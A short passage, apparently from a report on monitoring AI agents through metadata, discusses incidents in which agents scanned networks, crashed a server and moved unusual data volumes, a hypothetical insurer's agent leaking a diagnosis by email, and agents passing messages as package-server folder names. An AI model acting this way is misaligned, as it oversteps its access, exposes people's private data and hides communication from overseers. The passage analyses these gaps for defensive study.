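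Metadata worked better for detection here than in Zavrak's experiment, partly because these agents scanned networks, crashed a server and moved unusual amounts of data. The insurer's agent could leak a diagnosis in one normal-sized email without setting off any of these alerts.

The incidents are also a poor guide to how often such alerts work. Both happened during security tests with reduced safeguards, and both are public because somebody noticed them and the organisations disclosed them. An incident that set off no alert, or whose records nobody read, would not have become public this way.

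The message board also shows that metadata can be hard to separate from payload. The agents wrote many of their messages as folder names on the package server, so a server log that left out all file contents but kept the folder names would have preserved those messages word for word.
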